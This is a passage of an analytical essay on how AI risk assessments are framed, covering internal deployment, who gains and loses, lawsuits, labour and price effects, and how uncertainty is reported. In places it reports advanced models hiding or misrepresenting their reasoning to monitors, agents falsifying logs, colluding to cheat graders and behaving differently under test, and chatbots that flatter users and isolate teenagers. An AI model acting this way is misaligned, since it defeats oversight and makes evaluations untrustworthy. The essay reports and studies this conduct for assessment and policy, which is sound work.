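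If a company keeps its strongest model internal, an assessment triggered by public release never takes place. Yet Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Most of this comes from unnamed people, so it is hard to tell how widely these fears are shared, but Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

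Internal use of an AI model can be riskier than public use for several reasons. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their own researchers versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. Outsiders also get no warning signs, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test the model.

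Kwon and Casper also compared how four sets of rules, enacted or proposed in 2025, treat internal use. Laws in California and New York cover it explicitly but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's rules seem to cover it, but companies owe regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. A proposed US federal law would be enforced only from external release. By contrast, inspectors are present at American nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial plans before they test a medicine on people.

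The law may be more flexible than this suggests. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release. But a law that could be read this way is weaker than one that imposes a clear duty, especially when regulators may not know the model exists. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) also wants safeguards to cover risky uses behind closed doors.

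A proposal by Patel (2026) would join the two questions. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the next model's training. He would require companies to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to develop another.

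Patel's argument is strong when the worry is that nobody can control the model, but weaker when it is misuse. An obedient model could be dangerous if millions of strangers can use it, but fairly safe if only a few hundred vetted researchers can. Another model might be harmless as a chatbot behind good filters, but dangerous once it can rewrite the company's code. An assessor therefore needs to ask about release and internal use separately.

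Neither answer settles whether the company should train a more powerful model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He therefore proposes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how quickly AI can improve AI. He suggests a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help develop a better one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

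Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many years it will take to make very powerful AI safe and whether China would agree to slow down. Expert forecasts can help with these, which is one reason to keep forecasting after widening the question.

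### Jasanoff on vague threats and specific promises

In the Harvard podcast, Jasanoff complained that people link AI with extinction but say very little about how it would happen. She asked whether they imagine AI taking over nuclear arsenals or displacing people's capacity to think. But the promises struck her as specific, and this "imbalance in the imagination" troubled her. She added that in America talk of promise usually overshadows talk of fear, and that societies invest less in brakes than in accelerators.

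Jasanoff also objected to treating ethics as an add-on, where people start with what a technology can do and then look for ethical problems. She would start with the kind of society people want and ask where the technology helps or hurts. She recalled a meeting on nanotechnology at which someone asked whether bioethics had ever told researchers to stop a line of work, and nobody could name a case. One meeting is thin evidence about a whole field, but it illustrates her concern that ethicists who arrive after the main decision may only be able to adjust the details.

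Jasanoff's remark about pathways was partly right in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". But some routes had been written down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sorts the arguments into two groups, those about accidents and misuse and those about AI systems adopting goals that conflict with human interests, and cites work going back to 2008. Jasanoff was talking about the media and fiction, where the details are often missing.

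Researchers have since become more specific. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, shared her complaint and in response mapped example pathways for six risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. The weapons pathway starts with a model that has dangerous knowledge, continues with the release of a pathogen, for example, and ends in mass injury and death. However, Chin counts events that kill several million people as catastrophes, so a complete pathway need not end in extinction.

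Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) address that gap in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* In their main illustration, a hazard causes real damage, the damage spreads widely, intervention fails, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to preserve or recover what they need. They insist that every step needs its own argument, because people live in many places and some may survive even a global disaster. They also describe a slower route without a sudden disaster, in which people hand over important decisions to AI until they lose meaningful influence and any realistic way of regaining it. This resembles the second of Jasanoff's guesses, about displacing the capacity to think.

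So her criticism is less accurate now than it was in 2024. The steps are clearer, but the evidence for the later ones is still weak, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the whole chain. Some of the remaining vagueness is justified, because they deliberately leave out operational detail that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

The contrast with promises is also less sharp than Jasanoff suggests. Amodei predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The prediction specifies a result and a timeframe, but a reader could ask for the intermediate steps, just as with predictions of harm. An assessment should apply the same standard to the benefits it cites as to the harms.

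### Three visions of AI risk

Groups' different pictures of the future influence which questions they ask. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) study these pictures using Jasanoff's concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a future that people hope to reach through science and technology. They chose one manifesto-like text for each of three groups and compared how the texts describe the future, the social order, the role of science and technology, and how much people can still change.

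The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, represents concern about existential risk. It supports international limits on AI development and a global "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who expect technology and free markets to solve humanity's material problems. He sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars of AI, who focus on inequality and harms that are already happening. It wants affected communities to help decide what researchers build, and it treats refusing to build something as a legitimate choice.

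Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless society adopts their preferred remedy, and they find similar assumptions in government policy. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, as if their risks would stay the same in every setting. A 2023 American executive order used the computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation, which treats scale as a sign of danger. A 2025 order instead presents AI as a race that the United States must lead, which makes regulation look like a handicap.

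The study usefully shows how a vision of the future can narrow the choice of policies, but it does not show that these visions caused the policies. The authors acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers. Officials might have chosen a computing threshold because computing power is easy to measure. Three texts also cannot represent three large and varied groups. "This will happen unless we act" is a conditional prediction, so calling all three visions deterministic seems too strong, particularly in DAIR's case.

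Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a pragmatic approach, in which governments collect evidence about what AI does, run small trials and revise their policies. Critics might say that this would lead to endless pilot programs, but the two point to South Korea's response to COVID-19, where officials acted quickly and kept correcting their decisions. A harder objection is that some AI disasters might allow no second attempt. Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that foresight and precaution have a place, but leave open whether AI will give society the kind of near misses from which nuclear regulators learned. Their approach also frames the problem in a way that makes harms that have already happened easier to see.

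### A procedure for opening the frame

Jasanoff does not provide a procedure for revising a frame, but an assessor could use these four steps:

1. List the rival questions before training begins, including at least one to which "do not build it" is a possible answer.
2. Record who proposed each question and what they stand to gain or lose.
3. State which questions the assessment leaves out, and why.
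4. Fix a date for revising the choice, and name events that would bring the date forward.

In the dispute over unreleased models, the record would include Amodei's and Lifland's interests. Amodei, who prefers to ask how to build AI, runs a company that would have to stop developing new models during a pause. Lifland, who asks for a pause, writes for the AI Futures Project, which has its own plans for an international slowdown. These interests don't make either of them wrong, but recording them helps readers notice if every question on the list came from people with similar interests. The public should also be able to add questions, through methods such as citizens' assemblies.

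Stix and colleagues' report on internal use is a good example of stating what an assessment leaves out. It covers only the most advanced general systems, because these present the broadest and least familiar risks. It concentrates on two scenarios, loss of control and the undetected accumulation of power, and describes many others, including forms of misuse, as important but outside its scope. Readers can therefore see that a company could follow all the report's recommendations and still face serious risks.

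A revision date alone may not be enough for internal models, since companies can change them continuously. Kwon and Casper criticize the California and New York laws for not defining which changes require a new disclosure between regular reports. A company could agree to reconsider its questions whenever it gives a model a major new power, such as permission to start training runs. Specialists would still do the testing. Their results might also show that a question matters less than people thought, for instance because the model can't do the work that worried them.

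The procedure can fail because someone has already set the frame. Jasanoff notes that people may arrive too late, or may have to speak in the terms of a formal risk assessment that has no room for their objection. If a company starts its list after training a model, it can still ask whether to use or release the model, but no longer whether to train it. A delay like Anthropic's would be a good time to ask whether to train, provided cancelling the training run is a real option.

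An assessment can also fail when people widen its question until they cannot decide anything. Wang observes that a 2023 American executive order used "safety" to cover civil rights, jobs, biosecurity and much else. Wang sees this looseness as useful because it lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. But an assessor cannot give one useful verdict on all those subjects. It is better to answer a few questions separately, assign each to a particular decision, and list the rest for the next revision.

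People may still disagree when the deadline arrives, so they need to decide in advance what happens then. If training goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop, those who want to continue can win by prolonging the argument, and opponents can do the same if training has to wait for agreement.

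## Finding out who could be hurt and who gains

Once assessors have chosen a question, they need to know whom the answer will affect. Jasanoff's points about vulnerability and distribution work best as two linked steps. In the first, assessors list the people who could be hurt and find out what makes some of them easier to hurt than others. In the second, they work out what each group on the list would gain or lose, and look for people who would gain but aren't on the list. The second step depends on the first because the same loss can be much worse for one person than for another. Someone without savings might lose their home after losing a month's pay, which would only be a nuisance to someone with savings.

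### What statistical groups leave out

Risk analysts already sort people into groups. A chemical assessment might estimate risk separately for children, people with a genetic predisposition and people with the highest exposure. Jasanoff objects that analysts base these groups on physical and biological indicators and leave out history, place and social ties, which may strongly affect how well someone copes.

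Two women of seventy with equally healthy lungs live on the same street near a chemical plant. An analyst would put them in the same group. One has a car, and a daughter in the next town who would phone if she heard about a leak. The other has neither, and she ignores the plant's siren because it has gone off by mistake so often. The second woman is more likely to die in a leak, for reasons a toxicologist would not measure.

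Analysts could add income or car ownership to their categories, and Jasanoff acknowledges that by 2003 some had begun to include social and economic factors. But they still used populations as their unit of analysis, which hides differences within a group. She also objects that risk analysis treats people as passive. The woman who ignores the siren knows something important about the warning system, and the plant might fix the system if somebody asked her. Jasanoff thinks ordinary people can become "active subjects" again by helping to analyze their own vulnerability.

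Statistics are still necessary, because nobody can detect a one-in-a-million risk from personal experience, and people can live beside a source of pollution for years without knowing that it harms them. Local accounts can also be mistaken, or come mostly from the most confident residents. It would be sensible to use statistics to find out who is exposed, then ask some of those people what the statistics miss.

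Assessments of AI often start with much cruder groups. The Delphi panel rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, but these two groups cover almost everyone, so the ratings are little help to an assessor deciding whom to talk to first.

### Why officials ask late about gains and losses

Most of Jasanoff's examples of neglected distribution come from biotechnology. European policymakers considered adding a "fourth hurdle" to the safety, quality and efficacy tests for new products, which would judge their social and economic impact. A hormone that makes cows give more milk might pass the first three tests and still put small dairy farms out of business. According to Jasanoff, Europe abandoned the idea after a brief debate.

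Officials can find out who would lose from a new product without giving the losers a veto. There is a reasonable case against a veto, because most useful inventions take away somebody's livelihood, and a regulator that refused approval for that reason would end up protecting existing businesses from competition. But officials who know who would lose might slow the product's introduction or help people find other work. If they drop the test altogether, nobody has a duty to find out who would lose.

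The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on new technologies, and Jasanoff writes that it arguably had a duty to evaluate their social and economic effects. Congress closed it in 1995. In 1994, President Clinton told federal agencies to develop strategies for environmental justice, which concerns the pollution that minority and low-income communities live with, but Jasanoff saw few dramatic results.

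Governments have relied more on ethics committees, but Jasanoff complains that governments often use these committees as "end-of-pipe" devices. The phrase comes from pollution control, where a filter at the end of a pipe cleans up waste without changing how the factory works. Such a committee can reassure the public, but it meets too late to do much about who will gain. In her article for the Rathenau Instituut, Jasanoff adds that these committees too often put individual values, such as bodily integrity, above collective ones, such as equality. For example, they might check that every patient in a trial consented, but not ask who will be able to afford the treatment.

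Jasanoff gives each of these cases only a sentence or two, so they are weak evidence that asking earlier would have led to better decisions. She discusses sterile seeds in more detail. In 1998 a small American cotton seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a technique for making crops produce seed that will not grow. Farmers could not save seed from a genetically modified crop for the next season and would have to buy more. The technology was still years from the market when rumors spread that Monsanto, a large biotechnology company, would buy the firm. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), named the technique "Terminator" after the film and built alliances with organizations including the Rockefeller Foundation, and Monsanto backed down.

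A test of whether the crop was safe to eat would have missed RAFI's objection. Poor farmers who depend on saved seed could have lost a great deal, much of it to the seed company's gain, while farmers who buy new seed every year would have lost little. The campaign also shows that people can ask who would lose and who would gain long before a product exists.

Jasanoff reads the episode as a popular form of technology assessment that made up for the failure of official processes. But depending on campaigners for this is risky. RAFI had a memorable name and powerful allies, which many groups lack, and a campaign has little reason to give the other side a full hearing. Sterile seed might also have helped stop modified genes from spreading to neighboring fields. Jasanoff warns that activists may take over such decisions on their own terms if governments do not offer people a better way to take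 part.

### What one expected death can hide

Analysts often summarize a danger as an expected number of deaths, which they get by multiplying the number of people exposed by each person's chance of dying. The expected number is one if a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, or if a thousand people each face a one-in-a-thousand risk. It is also one if a single accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people together.

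| Case | People exposed | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
| Concentrated | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| All or nothing | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that deaths are independent in the first two cases. With n people who each have a 1/n chance of dying, the chance that they all survive is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for any large n. The chances of one death, two deaths and so on are also nearly the same in both cases. Even if an analyst reported the probability of each possible death toll, a reader could not tell whether the risk was spread over a city or concentrated in a village, where each person's risk is 1,000 times higher.

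A company could ask a thousand villagers for their consent by holding a meeting and explaining the danger. Each villager would have a good reason to attend. Nobody can get individual consent from a million people, and few of them would spend an evening discussing a one-in-a-million risk, so somebody else has to decide for them.

Compensation would also differ between the two places. If the project set aside $10 million for the people it puts at risk, each person would get $10 in the city and $10,000 in the village. Both groups would get the same amount per unit of risk, but someone might accept $10 for the tiny risk and refuse $10,000 for the larger one. A cost-benefit analysis may not require the company to pay anyone, because it usually compares total gains with total losses. If the project is worth $50 million to its owners and analysts value the expected death at $10 million, the project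 passes the analysis even if the villagers get nothing.

The total also leaves out who bears the loss. The thousand people could be well-paid workers who know about the danger, or children who live next to the fence. In the all-or-nothing case, an accident would also kill the relatives and neighbors who would have looked after a bereaved family.

Expected deaths are still worth calculating. A project expected to kill fifty people is usually worse than one expected to kill one person, and an assessor who looked only at fairness could miss that. But assessors should also describe who those people are likely to be when they report the total.

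### Chatbots and children

AI assessors can apply both steps to evidence from 2026. They also have to check whether AI caused each loss, because a loss that coincides with a new technology can have other causes.

On October 14, the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

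Jasanoff finds standard groups such as "children" too coarse. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities. If that is true, the danger depends partly on social ties, which the category "children" does not capture. A teenager who talks to a parent every evening has some protection that a lonely teenager of the same age lacks.

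OpenAI replied that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are compatible with serious harm to a few teenagers, whom an assessor would want to know about. If 98 teenagers out of 100 spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other two spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

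Teenagers who get help with schoolwork gain from the chatbot. OpenAI gains users, and the states allege that it keeps them by making its models flattering and apparently compassionate. If the allegations are right, injured users and their families lose. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). It would be useful to know how much of any money would reach the families. Florida sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, so he could bear some of the loss himself.

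None of this yet establishes that ChatGPT caused the injuries. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent findings. A court could also rule that OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether a chatbot caused any particular death. Conversation records can show what the model wrote to someone in distress, but it is much harder to know what that person would have done without the chatbot.

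### Call center jobs

For job losses, researchers can at least compare large numbers of workers. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009 for which the company has figures, only the latest eight showed a fall from a year earlier.

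Many workers who leave find another office job, so the average worker's prospects look tolerable, but the new job often pays less. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent.

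Call centers have long been one of the more reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries. Revelio Labs cites an International Labour Organization paper which found that the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in those countries but include many of the entry-level office jobs that gave women and young people a start. If companies cut back by hiring less, some of the people who lose most will never have worked in a call center, so an assessor who interviewed only current employees would miss them.

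Call center companies expect to gain from AI. TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The companies' clients may get cheaper service, and some workers may benefit too. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more problems per hour and helped the least experienced most.

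The evidence that AI caused the decline is suggestive but not conclusive. Revelio Labs found that call center employment in middle-income countries followed the same trend as other office employment before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call center employment stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something else could have affected only call centers. The company says the decline "coincided with the rise of AI chatbots", but the timing alone does not show that AI caused it.

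However, Punongbayan reports that contact centers and related firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is helping the industry expand. This is compatible with a worldwide fall, because one country can grow while others shrink. Punongbayan points out that industry totals cannot isolate the effect of AI in either direction, since hiring might have been stronger without it. He adds that American proposals to discourage offshoring could also be making clients hesitate.

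### Workers' share of American income

The cause is even harder to identify from national figures. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits have fallen below half of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing goods and services in the country. If they stay below half for the full year, it will be the only year since 1929 in which that has happened.

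The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The gains have gone to companies and their investors, although some workers are also investors through their pensions.

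Workers' share of national income can fall even when their pay rises. If national income grows from 100 to 110 and workers' income grows from 50 to 54, their share drops from 50 percent to about 49. The share also includes both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wages, so an assessor can use it to see roughly how income divides between workers and owners, but not which workers are losing.

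AI probably does not explain most of this fall. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, more than two decades after the 63.9 percent figure. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, attributes the decline to automation in general, globalization and weaker unions. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. AI may be adding to the fall now, but the totals cannot show by how much. The figures belong in an AI assessment mainly as background, because any further loss from automation would follow a long decline in workers' share.

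### Phone prices

Phone prices have a clearer link to AI, though few risk assessments would consider them. Data centers need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and computers. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December forecast from the market research company IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682.

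The average overstates how much the price of any one phone has risen. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average goes up when cheap models disappear, even if every other price stays the same. Suppose a shop sells two phones at $100 and one at $700, for an average of $300. If it stops selling one of the $100 phones, the average rises to $400. But IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 percent.

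This average can also hide the worst loss. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Someone who could afford only a $90 phone will probably have an old phone or none, which no price index will record. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) predicted in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that shipments to emerging markets would fall by more than 20 percent that year. They noted that buyers in countries such as the US and UK can more often spread the cost with interest-free loans, so two people with the same income could fare quite differently depending on where they live.

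Memory makers gain from the higher prices, and AI companies and their customers get the computing capacity. Apple also gains on its competitors. IDC expected Apple's share of the market to reach a record 23.6 percent in 2026. People who buy cheap Android phones bear most of the losses, and many of them may rarely use the AI services that the data centers provide.

Of these economic changes, the rise in phone prices has the firmest connection to AI, because the mechanism is simple and IDC names demand from AI data centers as the main driver of the fall in shipments. But these forecasts come from one company, which revised them repeatedly during 2026. Chipmakers and phone companies also chose which products to favor when memory ran short. A safety test on a model would not detect this harm, which comes from building and running data centers rather than from the model's behavior.

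### When the harm would fall on everyone

Someone worried about extinction may find all this irrelevant. If AI killed everyone, all would be equally victims, and a careful study of phone buyers would have been a poor use of time. Jasanoff accepts part of this. Following Ulrich Beck, she writes that modern risks can act as "a great equalizer of classes", and she gives defeat in war as an example. In an essay written after the attacks of September 2001, she argued that no society, rich or poor, can avoid the risks of modern technology, but stressed that vulnerability is distributed very unevenly.

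Identifying who is vulnerable is simple for extinction, because everyone is, but it takes longer for smaller catastrophes, in which people's chances of survival would depend on where they lived, what supplies they had stored and who would help them.

The distribution step matters even for extinction, because people would not share equally in the benefits of taking the risk. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance (an invented number) of killing everyone and will otherwise produce great wealth and new medicines. An investor who expects a fortune might accept that gamble, and so might a dying patient who hopes for a cure. A healthy child in a country that would get the medicines decades late faces the same chance of death, with at least as much to lose and far less to gain.

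Compensation cannot correct this afterwards, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Any agreement has to be reached beforehand, and eight billion people could reach one only through some form of representation.

The power to take the risk is even more concentrated than the benefits. A few companies decide whether to train the most capable models, and their owners and staff stand to gain more than almost anyone else if things go well. Even if they are honest and careful, they may accept a risk that most people would refuse. The state lawsuits are partly an attempt to move the decision outside the companies, although a court in one American state is an odd place to settle a risk to the whole world. Xinhua reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values, which would put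 the burden of proof on the developers. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that in November California also accused OpenAI of developing models that could put the public at risk.

People who worry about extinction are right that fairness is no substitute for safety. Giving everyone on Earth an equal share in an AI company would not make its models less dangerous, and if the evidence showed that a model was likely to kill everyone, we could stop it without first studying who benefits. The decision is harder when experts disagree about how likely that is, or agree that the risk is small but disagree about whether to accept it. In those cases, an estimate of the risk should come with a list of who would profit from taking it and who has the power to refuse.

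## Stating what is not known and learning from failures

Experts can disagree about a danger for different reasons. They may lack data that someone could collect in a month, they may have no past cases to count, or they may disagree about what would count as harm. A decision-maker who sees only a percentage can't tell whether to wait for more research, hold a public debate or prepare for surprises.

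### Four kinds of not knowing

In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, the British science studies scholar Wynne (2019) restates definitions he first published in 1992. His categories overlap with those in a similar scheme that Andy Stirling published in *Nature* in 2010. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes the two scales behind Stirling's scheme, which are how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihoods.

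| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods known | Risk | Ambiguity |
| Likelihoods not known | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Risk is the easiest of the four to handle. A company might know from millions of past conversations that its filter misses 2 in every 10,000 requests for help with credit card fraud. If users keep behaving the same way, the company can estimate next month's losses by multiplying that rate by the expected number of such requests and the average loss per missed request.

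The possibility that a terrorist will use a model to make a biological weapon is a case of uncertainty, because analysts can describe the outcome in detail but have no series of past cases from which to estimate how often it will happen.

Ambiguity would remain even if researchers knew exactly how many teenagers talk to a chatbot for four hours a day. One parent might see company for a lonely child, while another might see a child losing the habit of talking to people. Stirling points out that experts can also ask different questions of the same evidence, such as "what is safest?" or "is this worse than what we have now?"

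People can give examples of ignorance only in retrospect. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of the agents deliberately risked failing their own task so that others could learn how to cheat. An assessor listing possible outcomes a year earlier would probably not have thought of that.

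Ignorance can turn into uncertainty, as in Wynne's example of CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Experts approved them in the 1960s without knowing that they rose into the stratosphere and reacted there. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. For the next decade, people knew this damage was possible but argued about how likely it was. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

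The distinction between risk and uncertainty can matter in practice, because two estimates of 5 percent can call for different decisions. Another month of data will hardly change an estimate based on 10,000 past cases, but next week's news might double one that is an average of guesses, so in the second case it is worth giving something up to keep other options open. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction matters. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarizes Dominic Roser's argument that it is irrelevant in practice, because people can almost always come up with a probability and should use even a poor one if it is the best they have. That is reasonable when a decision cannot wait, but it is little help with ambiguity, where people disagree about what they are estimating the probability of.

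### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a company asks a model for help with a weapon 1,000 times, and the model refuses every time. Its failure rate might be zero, but a model that rarely fails could also refuse all 1,000 requests by luck. Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate would have to be to make that implausible.

Call the failure rate p. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 1,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. By convention, a 95 percent upper bound rules out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is therefore the value of p for which

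(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 1,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 1,000 × p is about 3, and p is about 0.003, or 0.3 percent. For any large number of clean tests, the bound is about 3 divided by that number.

This means that a model with a failure rate of 0.3 percent would pass all 1,000 tests only about one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.3 percent, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the model beforehand.

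A clean record in 1,000 tests is weaker evidence than it may sound. A model that fails an average of once in every 1,000 attempts would still pass every test 37 percent of the time. At the upper bound of a 0.3 percent failure rate, a million such requests would produce about 3,000 failures. To lower that bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If the company asked 100 questions ten times each, and the model always treated the same question in the same way, it has run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 percent. Tests can also lose their independence when agents communicate. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages. If one agent discovers how to cheat and tells hundreds of others, their results provide much less evidence than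 the evaluators think.

Even a perfect calculation covers only the conditions tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during a hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. If OpenAI had found a bound of 0.3 percent in that setting, the rate without those protections could have been 30 percent or more.

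Testers also count only the failures they have defined. For example, a thousand refusals to help with weapons provide no evidence about whether the model discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents.

A model might also behave well because it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this because it would pass those too. OpenAI found that its agents often reasoned about how the grader would score them. In 96 of about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions. The falsifications they noticed were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better-hidden cases. Agents may also behave worse when tested. OpenAI's later measurements suggest that its agents behaved much worse in the July tests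 than they would have in ChatGPT.

### Reporting the result in plain words

An assessment could report the imaginary test like this:

> In 1,000 tests, the model never helped with a weapon. A model that failed 3 times in every 1,000 would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in 20, so we cannot rule out failure rates up to that level. If people made a million such requests, that could mean 3,000 failures. All our tests were in English and took less than an hour. We did not look for other kinds of harm. In 40 tests the model wrote that it might be under evaluation, and we do not know how it behaves when it thinks it is not. Two of our five reviewers consider the tests too easy, and we attach their reasons.

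The last sentence records a disagreement that many committees would have negotiated away. Stirling, who has sat on such committees, thinks advisers should set out several reasonable interpretations, with the assumptions behind each. He cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Taken together, they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that people with an interest in the result have an incentive to choose the assumptions that give the number they want.

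Officials may object that they need one answer. Civil servants told Stirling that his way of presenting expert views on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use" in practical policy-making. When he showed the results to the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, she liked having the alternatives laid out. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, but the Bank of England has worked in a similar way for years. It publishes the reasons members of its interest rate committee made different recommendations, and the committee still sets a rate. Companies could exploit this openness by paying for a dissenting opinion, so readers also need to know who the dissenters are and whether their reasons are sound.

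### What an admission of ignorance changes

At a public meeting in London in 2001, a member of a British commission on biotechnology asked about "unknown unknowns" in genetically modified plants. The chair of the committee that assessed these plants asked which unknowns. The member replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and suggested adding a warning to the committee's advice to ministers. The chair refused, saying that scientists could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

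Wynne quotes this as evidence that senior scientists do not understand the problem. But the chair had a point, because a minister can do nothing with a warning that applies equally to everything. Wynne gives a better answer elsewhere in the same talk, which is that nobody can measure ignorance, but people can identify conditions in which it is likely to be greater, such as a rush to make money from research that scientists barely understand. By that standard, an assessor should expect more surprises from a model trained with a new method and released within weeks than from a small update to one that people have used for a year.

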